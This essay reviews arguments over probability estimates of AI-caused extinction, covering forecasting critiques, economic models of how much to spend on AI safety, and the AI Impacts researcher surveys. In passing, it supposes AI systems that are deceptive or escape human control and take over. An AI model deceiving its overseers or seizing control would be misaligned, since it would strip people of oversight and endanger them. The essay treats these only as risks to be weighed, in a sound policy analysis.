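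Alexander's most disputed claim is that somebody who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani devoted a podcast episode, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, to answering his five arguments, and objected strongly to his use of 50%. One difficulty is that the figure depends on how the possibilities are divided. If the outcomes are destruction and survival, each gets a half. If survival is split into "humans keep control" and "humans lose control but live", there are three outcomes, and destruction gets a third. However, Alexander applies the 50% only to an imaginary person who knows nothing, and his own figure in that essay for AI killing everyone before 2100 was 20%. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, an attack on Alexander's views about AI, gives Alexander's range as one in five to one in three.

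Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that people can assign probabilities to unique events. They object that the probabilities given for AI catastrophe are unreliable and that governments need something better. Alexander's best reply is that a forecaster's skill can make a probability useful even if no formula produces it. For example, the forecasting team Samotsvety might give a 17% chance of a president's impeachment. Because the team is well calibrated, an oil trader would do better to use that number than to guess. It remains open whether anyone could demonstrate similar skill at forecasting extinction.

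### Testing forecasters on rare events

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at ordinary questions carries over to forecasts of AI catastrophe. Most people would not believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Long-range forecasts also take too long to check. Some researchers avoid the wait by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. It did as well as ordinary scoring on questions about the effects of Covid-19 policies. But forecasters who all lack evidence can agree and still be wrong. They can also score well by staying close to the median estimates published from earlier tournaments.

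Their most technical objection is that a track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tail risks, meaning very unlikely harms with very large consequences. In their example, forecasters F and G know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F reports them exactly. G does too, except that G reports anything below 1% as 1%, even if the true probability is 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that F, though the better forecaster, would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

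They derive these figures by comparing F's expected advantage with the random error in an average score. G's minimum forecast, ε, is 0.01, so the two forecasts differ only on the 1% of events with a true probability below ε. On those events, F's expected advantage in the logarithmic score is of order ε, so across all events it is of order ε², or about 1 in 10,000. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the random error in an average of N scores is about √(0.1/N). For this error to be small compared with ε², N must be of order 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million. Under the Brier score, F's advantage is only of order ε³, so N must be of order 1/ε⁶, which is a trillion.

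The calculation assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events. Nearly all of the random error then comes from events with a true probability above 1%, where one of them may have had better luck. Tournaments usually give everybody the same questions. F and G would then have identical scores on every event with a true probability of at least 1%, so luck on those events would not affect the comparison.

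Narayanan and Kapoor did not work out this case, but it can be approximated. On the questions where the forecasters differ, F's average advantage in the logarithmic score and the variance of the difference between their scores are both about ε/4. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, F's expected lead must be 1.645 times the standard deviation of that lead. This takes 4 × 1.645²/ε questions, or about 1,100. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the forecasters differ on only one question in a hundred, so F needs about 110,000 questions in total.

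| What F and G forecast | Questions needed, logarithmic score | Questions needed, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| The same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | About 110,000 | About 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with true probabilities below 1% | About 1,100 | About 800 |

The bottom two rows are rough because they treat F's lead as normally distributed, even though few of the unlikely events will happen. They still make intuitive sense. If G gives each of 1,100 events a 1% chance, about 11 should happen by G's forecasts, but the true probabilities average 0.5%, so only five or six will.

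Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. Suppose somebody gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events whose real chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If 1% had been right, there would have been only a 5% chance of none happening.

Scoring a large set of unlikely events separately can reveal whether a forecaster overestimates tail risks, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to call such overestimation "empirically undetectable". They are right that a forecaster's overall record can hide it, because ordinary questions have far more influence on the total score. But a test on rare earthquakes, coups and bankruptcies could show that someone habitually says 1% when they should say 0.01%. That would be a reason to distrust their 1% estimate for extinction.

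Passing such a test would be much less informative, because it would show that a forecaster can recognise unlikely earthquakes and coups, but not that they understand superintelligent AI. Nobody could assemble a set of resolved questions about extinction.

Tetlock is now involved in a partial substitute, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook. As Harford describes it, AI forecasters predict the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Harford thinks people might learn something about the larger losses from the smaller ones, which they can observe.

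An estimate of extinction risk from terrorism illustrates how little such probabilities might reveal. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal used a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gave a 3 in a billion chance that terrorists would cause extinction in the next 50 years. The blogger advises against taking this number seriously, because the pattern holds across three orders of magnitude and the estimate assumes that it holds for seven more. A slight downward curve would make the probability at least a thousand times smaller. There is even less data for AI, because it has caused far fewer deaths than terrorism and the systems that people fear don't exist yet.

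### Whether the estimates are likely to be too high

Averaging forecasts that nobody can check individually helps only if the forecasters' errors differ, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most of the errors are upwards. Many people become AI researchers because they believe that AI can change the world, and then work with others who believe the same. Like King, Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high p(doom) has become a sign of loyalty in the AI safety community. Even professional forecasters overlap heavily with the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. If election forecasters all overestimated incumbents' chances, they would discover the mistake after a few elections, but forecasters have no similar way to correct their estimates of extinction risk.

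They add that the scoring rules themselves encourage high numbers. Because the logarithmic score penalizes a mistaken 0% so heavily, they think an unsure forecaster should choose a figure near the top of their range. This is a mistake, because the forecaster does best by reporting the mean, a result they give in one of their own footnotes. A person who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 50 should report about 1%. That is far above the lower figure but, like Bates's averages, it is the right number for calculating expected deaths.

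titotal describes a more ordinary way of ending up too high. A man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes is asked how likely the one at Yellowstone is to have a huge eruption in the next 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to be 99% sure that it won't, so he says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000. He meant to be humble, but in effect he assumed that anything he didn't understand must have at least a 1 in 20 chance of happening.

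The form of the question can have an even larger effect. In research that titotal quotes, members of the public gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. When the researchers gave them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. The respondents were college graduates rather than people who had studied AI, but the result shows that an answer can depend almost entirely on the scale offered. Asking for percentages may discourage answers below 1%, and mentioning lightning may encourage tiny ones.

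titotal also points out that probabilities have no natural lower limit. A person guessing the population of Tanzania knows that it is under a billion and more than a few thousand, which limits the possible error. A probability of extinction could be 1% or one in a trillion. In one group of AI experts, estimates of the chance of extinction within five years ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. An influential early estimate can then pull others towards it and create a false consensus. titotal concludes that the estimates are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

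These problems are good reason to expect large errors, but weaker reason to expect errors in one particular direction. Some biases make people underestimate danger. titotal mentions the tendencies to assume that the future will resemble the past and to avoid frightening information. People who earn a living by building AI also have a motive to think it safe. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the estimates could be too low, but set this possibility aside because they hold that people demanding restrictions must justify their numbers. That argument is about the burden of proof and doesn't help show that the numbers are too high.

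### Likelihood and analytic confidence

Much of this dispute, like Thorstad's criticism of Carlsmith, is about analytic confidence. Alexander thinks a probability doesn't need to convey analytic confidence as well. The chance of heads is 50% for a coin known to be fair, for a coin biased in an unknown direction, and for an unfamiliar process whose two outcomes somebody has arbitrarily labelled heads and tails. A listener who wants to know how much evidence supports the 50% can ask.

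He is right about somebody placing a single bet, since standard decision theory gives the same advice in all three cases. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2018) explains why public decisions can be different. American jurors should not convict a defendant merely because guilt seems likely, since a conviction requires concrete evidence. Many people apply the same principle to governments and think it is wrong for policies to harm people without a solid justification. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about freedom is a version of this view.

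Friedman and Zeckhauser divide analytic confidence into three parts:

- **Reliability of the evidence** is the extent to which an estimate depends on facts about the case and not on what the analyst believed beforehand.
- **Range of reasonable opinion** is how widely sensible people could differ after seeing the evidence.
- **Responsiveness to new information** is how much further investigation would be likely to change the estimate in the time available.

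Two American decisions show why the last of these matters. In 2007, US intelligence analysts were almost certain that the Syrian site al-Kibar was part of a weapons programme. But they couldn't find the rest of the programme, so they reported low confidence, and President George W. Bush decided not to attack. The reactor there was years from producing material for a bomb, which left time to learn more. In 2011, President Obama's advisers gave probabilities from 60% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Pakistan. Although this judgement was less certain than the one about al-Kibar, Obama ordered a raid because the analysts had run out of useful ways to investigate and bin Laden might leave.

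The differences between the numbers also led to a useful conversation, from which Obama learned something he would not have learned from their average. When he asked why his advisers disagreed, the CIA's deputy director, who had said 60%, explained that mistakes about Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence. The officials with higher estimates had recent successes in finding terrorists.

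Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials could use these distinctions in a study of 223 national security professionals at the National War College. The participants read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a terrorist threat to air travel, and the researchers randomly varied the stated probability and the three kinds of confidence. All four affected the participants' judgements. Responsiveness to new information affected whether they wanted to wait at least twice as much as it affected their other answers. The scenarios were short and imaginary, but the results suggest that a briefing could give a probability and a frank account of its basis without overwhelming its readers.

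Narayanan and Kapoor apply the scheme to AI risk and conclude that the estimates do badly on evidence and on range of opinion. They don't discuss responsiveness, although it bears on whether governments should wait. Waiting is sensible, as it was with al-Kibar, if research is likely to settle the question soon and catastrophe is decades away. But low confidence is a poor reason for delay if dangerous systems could arrive before research settles the question.

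In 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that little evidence could change anybody's beliefs about extinction from AI, but their view later changed. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI catastrophe to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or not, and further measurements settled which. A 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because it mostly reflects decisions that nobody has made yet. The essay treats catastrophic misalignment like the asteroid, because its true risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is.

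The comparison makes a good case for funding research, but it is only partly convincing as an account of the risk. Researchers may find out whether a given training method tends to produce deceptive systems. But whether companies will use that method anyway, and whether governments will stop them, depends on future decisions, as nuclear war does.

### Choosing policies without an agreed probability

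The usual way to use a probability in policy is to multiply it by the size of the harm and compare the result with the cost of prevention. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this for AI, partly because an enormous harm can make even a tiny and baseless probability seem decisive. They add in *AI as Normal Technology* that nobody knows the other quantities in the calculation either, and that limiting who can obtain powerful AI might even increase the risk of catastrophe. Harford also doubts that better numbers would be enough. He describes a mainframe computer company that carefully forecast world demand for computing power but didn't think seriously about what form it would take. Even if the forecast had been exactly right, the company wouldn't have known that customers would want laptops and games consoles.

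Narayanan and Kapoor do see a role for forecasts of AI milestones, such as its effects on jobs or military spending, because these resolve soon enough for forecasters to build a track record. But the questions have to be worded precisely. In 2024, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

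For the larger risks, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do some good even if the danger is negligible. Examples in the later essay include protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents, early-warning systems and more funding for research on risks. The economist Charles Manski argues more generally that policy analysts should report ranges instead of single predictions, and that governments can still make reasonable choices with them. If estimates of a risk run from 0.01% to 10%, for example, a cheap measure that is worthwhile at 0.01% is worthwhile across the whole range. A government has to decide which estimates to believe only if a measure becomes worthwhile somewhere within the range, say above 1%.

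Some important choices are of this second kind. *AI as Normal Technology* says that wide access to powerful models would help defenders and prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Restricting access would have the opposite effects. The paper recommends promoting open releases cautiously for now and being ready to change course. Someone who thought loss of control was quite likely within ten years would not accept this advice, so it depends on a judgement that loss of control is unlikely.

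Readers of the 2024 essay had already raised this objection. One accepted that forecasts were unreliable and that good reference classes didn't exist, but asked how the essay could then claim that restrictions on AI development were unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The reader thought governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high. This reply is strong because the prediction that restrictions would backfire has no reference class either, and it needs as much justification as a p(doom) of 10%.

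Even without the prediction, Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that a state must justify limits on freedom, while a company doesn't have to justify releasing a model. Democracies don't always assign the burden of proof that way. A drug company must show that a new medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, and regulators don't have to estimate the probability of a disaster first. People who had no say in the release of an AI system might reasonably object to being exposed to its dangers, just as its developers might object to a ban. A legislature would ask developers for evidence of safety if it treated advanced AI like a new medicine, or ask the people who want restrictions for evidence of danger if it treated AI like ordinary software.

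## Economic models that take a probability of extinction as input

Some economists have applied to AI the kind of cost-benefit calculation that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. US agencies already use such calculations for small risks, to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use a figure of about $10 million.

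In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applied the $10 million value of a life to AI. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). This is a single payment to remove the whole risk, and it protects all the years a person has left. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP per person.

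The amount rises and falls in proportion to the probability:

| Risk of extinction | Worth paying per person to remove it | Share of one year's GDP per person | Best annual spending in Jones's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $1,000 | 1.2% | Nothing |
| 0.1% | $10,000 | 12% | Nothing |
| 1% | $100,000 | 118% | 15.8% of GDP |
| 10% | $1 million | 1,176% | About 40% of GDP |

The multiplication is least reliable in the bottom row, because economists estimate the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid small risks, and hardly anyone could pay twelve years' income to avoid a large one. The multiplication also leaves out whether money can reduce the risk at all. Jones built a model to deal with both problems, and the last column shows its results. The 40% comes from solving his equation for a 10% risk.

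### How much to spend on safety

In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years, after which everyone either dies or survives. They should keep adding to safety spending until another dollar of it does no more good than another dollar of consumption. At that point:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption (about 180), and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. With a cautious estimate of 0.01 for η and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so spending nearly 2% of GDP would be worthwhile.

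For his full results, Jones assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This result counts only people alive today. Including a future generation as large as the present population raises the best annual spending to 29.5% of GDP.

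In Jones's model, spending on safety is worthwhile only above a minimum level of risk. Under his main assumptions and a 1% risk, the first dollar spent saves lives worth about $4.20. At a 0.24% risk, it saves lives worth only $1, so below that level the best budget is zero. A sceptic and a worried person can both accept the model and still disagree about whether to spend anything. The effectiveness of spending matters just as much. Even with a 1% risk, the best budget is zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk, and nobody has measured how much it would remove.

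Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions to allow for the uncertainty. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. But these runs treated every risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely. When he extended the range to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. With a range of 0% to 0.1%, the best budget would usually have been zero. His conclusion that spending 1% of GDP is justified in "most" scenarios therefore depends on which scenarios he included.

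Jones also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York giving his personal views, added that people knew what Covid did and what staying at home cost, whereas the danger from AI and the way to invest against it are both less clear. He thought climate change, on which the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP, might be a closer comparison.

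### How much risk faster growth could justify

In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024), Jones asks whether to use advanced AI at all. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a yearly risk of extinction. He tries risks of 1% and 2%, which he describes as "completely made up".

A year of life for an average American is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so continuing is worthwhile. A 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so stopping at once is best. The break-even risk is about 1.7%.

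At the 1% risk, people should keep using the AI until they are rich enough for a year of life to be worth ten times their annual consumption. How long this takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and people should use the AI for 40 years. By then, consumption has risen 55-fold and the cumulative chance of extinction is 1 in 3. If the coefficient is 2, wellbeing has a ceiling, and people should stop after four and a half years, when the cumulative chance of extinction is 4%.

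A more useful version of the model doesn't need a probability of catastrophe as an input. Jones calculates the highest one-off risk worth accepting, which readers can compare with their own estimates. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner do the same in *The Economics of p(doom)*, where a well-meaning planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year and much faster growth after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. Their results are close to Jones's when the coefficient is 1, but far more cautious when it is higher:

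| Coefficient of risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, Jones (10% growth) | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner (30% growth) |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 45% |
| 1.5 | Not given | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | Not given |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5, so their main result is that the planner should reject any immediate risk above 0.28%. This threshold depends heavily on an assumption about how good life already is. With that coefficient, the wellbeing from consumption c is 2(1 − 1/√c), which can never exceed 2. Here c is a multiple of the level at which life is no better than death. Their published results imply that c is about 47,000 today, which gives a wellbeing of 1.99. Even unlimited growth could add less than half a percent to that, which is why the planner should accept so little risk.

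For someone who spends $47,000 a year, this means that living on anything over $1 a year is better than death, and that a year of life is worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones uses six, a figure taken from US policy. If Growiec and Prettner had used six, the highest acceptable risk would have been about 16%.

The coefficient is disputed. Growiec and Prettner cite studies that mostly put it above 1, but Lashkari derived values of 0.3 to 0.8 from research on how the value of a statistical life rises with income. Health benefits also matter. With a coefficient of 2, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model would rise from 4.9% to 29% if AI halved the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Extra years of life justify much more risk than extra consumption does because their value doesn't diminish in the same way.

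Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption the planner would give up for safety if AI development can't be stopped. With a coefficient of 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of it every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. Their further claim that even Yann LeCun's low estimate would justify giving up at least 10% is misleading, because the calculation starts after AI has taken over and assumes a risk of about 2% from then on. LeCun's overall estimate is below 0.01%, and Growiec and Prettner's illustration of his view includes only a 1% chance that advanced AI would take over.

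*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) argues that acknowledging the risk of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it. People who think the future may never come have reason to be impatient, and impatient people invest less in protecting the future.

### Pascal's wager and the lives of future people

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people unsure whether God exists should bet on God, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite cost. Similarly, if the stakes in a calculation about extinction are large enough, they can determine the result almost regardless of the probability.

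Jones shows how unhelpful infinite stakes can be. Suppose AI would bring infinite consumption. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 or less, any risk short of certain extinction is then worth accepting, a result he finds unappealing. With a higher coefficient and almost no discounting of the future, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because an endless future is at stake, but it can rise above 90% if AI also lengthens lives. Infinite stakes can therefore support either building AI or stopping it, just as Pascal's wager can support either belief or disbelief if a different god might punish believers. Jones's spending model avoids this problem by using finite values, which is why its best budget can fall to zero.

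In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, counting only the present generation, already justifies spending much more on prevention than governments do now. They want governments to avoid a common argument for preventing extinction, which appeals to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. They think governments that accepted this argument would have to impose extreme costs on people today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject that.

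"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" starts from Ord's estimates of risk over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. The paper defines a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a population of up to 9 billion. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. The chance from AI alone would be about 0.6%.

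The rest of this calculation is simple arithmetic on Ord's estimates, so the 1% is no better supported than those estimates. Shulman and Thornley call the AI estimates the most speculative of the three. They argue that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because often the risk only needs to exceed some low value.

### Whether a guessed probability makes the result worthless

If the probability is a guess, the recommended budget is a guess too, and a precise figure such as 15.8% of GDP can hide this. A column in the Indian newspaper DT Next called Jones's inputs "estimates, or guesstimates". Lashkari listed several reasons to distrust the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, including overconfidence and the effects of question wording. He also asked whether economists should treat the probability as known. An alternative is to take a range of probabilities and choose the policy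 that does best under the least favourable one. For safety spending, that would usually mean acting on the highest estimate in the range, so doubt about the numbers isn't necessarily a reason to spend less.

The usual defence of such calculations is that a government must decide how much to spend even if it refuses to calculate, and any choice, including spending nothing, reflects some judgement about the risk and the lives at stake. In *Existential AI risk*, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) worked out the value per life implied by US spending on asteroid defence. She estimated that about $3 billion had reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. For a population of 340 million, that is about 4,000 expected deaths prevented, at $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million.

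Scientists have good data on asteroids and a tested remedy, yet the government spent as if lives were worth a tenth of the usual amount. Even a better-founded probability of extinction from AI might therefore not lead to the budgets that Jones recommends. Chevalier suggests that people may consider extinction less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find very small probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave the cost to others, since everyone benefits when one country deflects an asteroid or makes AI safer.

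The defence is less convincing when used to infer a government's beliefs about AI from its spending. A government that spends nothing might think the risk is tiny, or that it is large but no available programme would reduce it. Having to choose also doesn't show that Jones's formula is the right way to choose.

The recommended share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk and the verdict on whether to build advanced AI both change as the probability of extinction goes from 0.01% to 10%. Cheap and effective measures to reduce the risk are worthwhile across that whole range. At 0.01%, the expected loss of American lives is worth $340 billion, so a programme that removed 1% of the risk would be worth $3.4 billion, and would be worthwhile if it cost $1 billion and did no other harm. Jones's model gives a budget of zero at 0.01% because it assumes that $1 billion would remove only about a thousandth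 of 1% of the risk. For small programmes, evidence about what the money would achieve may therefore be more useful than a better estimate of p(doom).

No government appears to have set a budget with one of these models. The closest any has come is a lecture by Andrew Leigh, an economist and minister in Australia's Treasury portfolio, which the Australian Treasury published as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Leigh cited both of Jones's papers and *The Economics of p(doom)*, and argued that governments that gave up cost-benefit analysis would have no disciplined way to weigh the loss. He wanted them to ask how a new technology would affect the risk of extinction as well as jobs and growth, but he did not propose a level of spending or a maximum acceptable risk. Chevalier noted in September 2025 that the US Congress and president had maintained spending on asteroid defence in the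 2026 budgets while cutting spending on AI risk.

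## Surveys of AI researchers and studies of the people who give numbers

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers which pace of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 35% chose a slower pace while 38% chose a faster one. The two questions are too different to measure how far opinion has moved, and neither produced probabilities. The main source of researchers' probabilities is still the AI Impacts survey series, which Jones cites in his economic work.

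### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that the 2024 results were coming soon, but they had not appeared by March 2026, so the 2023 figures are the latest available.

For that wave, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They reached 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for taking part, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The earlier waves covered only NeurIPS and ICML, with 352 replies in 2016 (21%) and 738 in 2022 (17%).

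Respondents answered two kinds of question about catastrophe. In the first, they assumed that machines would someday do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second asked directly for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each person saw one of three versions of this second question, chosen at random.

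| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming machines that beat humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances causing extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

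The 5% and the 14.4% for the next 100 years are the median and mean of the same 655 answers, though people often quote them as if they were rival findings. Most respondents gave low figures, and a minority gave very high ones that pulled up the mean.

Respondents gave a median twice as high for the question about inability to control AI as for the general one, even though extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction caused by AI advances and so can't be more likely. The mean was also 3.2 points higher, a gap that chance alone would produce less than one time in a hundred. The 2022 respondents had shown the same pattern, with medians of 5% for the general question and 10% for the narrower one. A likely reason is that naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine, as in the conjunction fallacy that complicated Carlsmith's estimate.

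The answer format also affected the estimates. When respondents assumed that the machines exist and divided 100% among five outcomes, they gave "extremely bad" outcomes a mean probability of 9.0%. When asked directly about extinction or disempowerment in general, they gave a mean of 16.2%. The first figure should be at least as high as the second, unless respondents think less capable AI is the greater danger.

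Answers about dates depended even more on wording. The combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. The 50% date for every task was 17 years away when respondents had to name the year, and 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for fixed years.

The median probability for extremely bad outcomes has been 5% in every published wave, even though the same surveys' forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. Researchers may think that the danger doesn't depend on when such machines arrive. Or many people may write 5% when they mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

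AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of the surveys, addresses an extreme version of that worry. Researchers might say 5% but mean one in a million, like the members of the public whose estimates collapsed when the question mentioned lightning. Grace replies that somebody who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which are hard to explain as rounding, and that people who had thought more about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. This is a good answer to the extreme version, but it is less effective against the possibility that researchers mean 1% or 2%.

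### How one answer became "half of AI researchers"

In 2022, 162 people answered the question about human inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more. By the following spring, people were presenting this as a finding about the whole profession.

In March 2023, the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the New York Times that half of the more than 700 researchers in a survey saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. They gave the size of the whole survey instead of the number who had answered that question. A month later, the physicist Max Tegmark wrote in Time that half of AI researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing human extinction, leaving out disempowerment.

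The claim's reliance on the wording that produced the highest answers is a bigger problem than its small sample. AI Impacts chose the 162 at random from its respondents, and a random sample of that size should be within about eight percentage points of the true share. In 2022, another 149 people answered the general question about AI advances, and their median was 5%. Still, 48% of the 559 people who divided 100% among five outcomes gave at least 10% to extremely bad ones, so "about half" was not a fluke.

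In 2023, the latest wave, the share of respondents who saw at least a 10% chance of something as bad as extinction fell to 38%. On the three direct questions, the share was 41% to 51%.

Grace warns that summarising the results as a risk of extinction can mislead people. The questions also covered permanent disempowerment or other extremely bad outcomes, so she acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the probability was for literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share was low, because several respondents wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind.

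Retellings of the 2023 survey contain similar mistakes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives 14.4% as researchers' mean estimate of "extinction risk", leaving out disempowerment. IFLScience reported the 5% medians as means, which made the mean estimate look about a third of its actual size. Even Grace and colleagues write in one place that up to 51.4% of respondents gave "greater than" 10%. That can't be right, because no more than half of a group can be above its median, and no question had a median over 10%. The paper's chart correctly uses "10% or higher". The treaty proposal *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the 38% accurately, including the assumption that AI can outperform humans at all tasks.

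### Who replied and who paid

About 85% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part, and critics suspect that those who worry about AI were more likely to reply. This could skew the results a great deal. If only a quarter of all AI researchers would give catastrophe at least a 10% chance, but 30% of them replied, compared with 10% of the other researchers, the overall response rate would be 15%. Half of the respondents would then give catastrophe at least a 10% chance.

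Grace thinks a bias that large is implausible. The invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) opened with a similarly neutral request for views on developments in the field. Few people left when they reached the questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Grace also checked whether some groups were less likely to take part. Women replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia also replied less often and gave higher estimates of the risk, so including more of them would have raised the result.

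Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about extinction is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, but their median was also 5%. Only 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest, so excluding them would have left the median much the same.

But this defence makes the 5% less impressive as expert opinion. If people who have barely considered the question give the same median as everyone else, the figure doesn't draw on much specialised knowledge. Researchers who publish on image recognition learn a lot about training neural networks but little about whether governments would contain a dangerous AI system, the question that divided Carlsmith from the superforecasters.

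Other critics distrust the people behind the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt linked the survey to effective altruism and described a growing reluctance to let that movement set the agenda for the AI industry and its regulation. Grace said criticism of her ties to the movement was "probably hard to head off", but noted that she had also written about the arguments against fearing AI.

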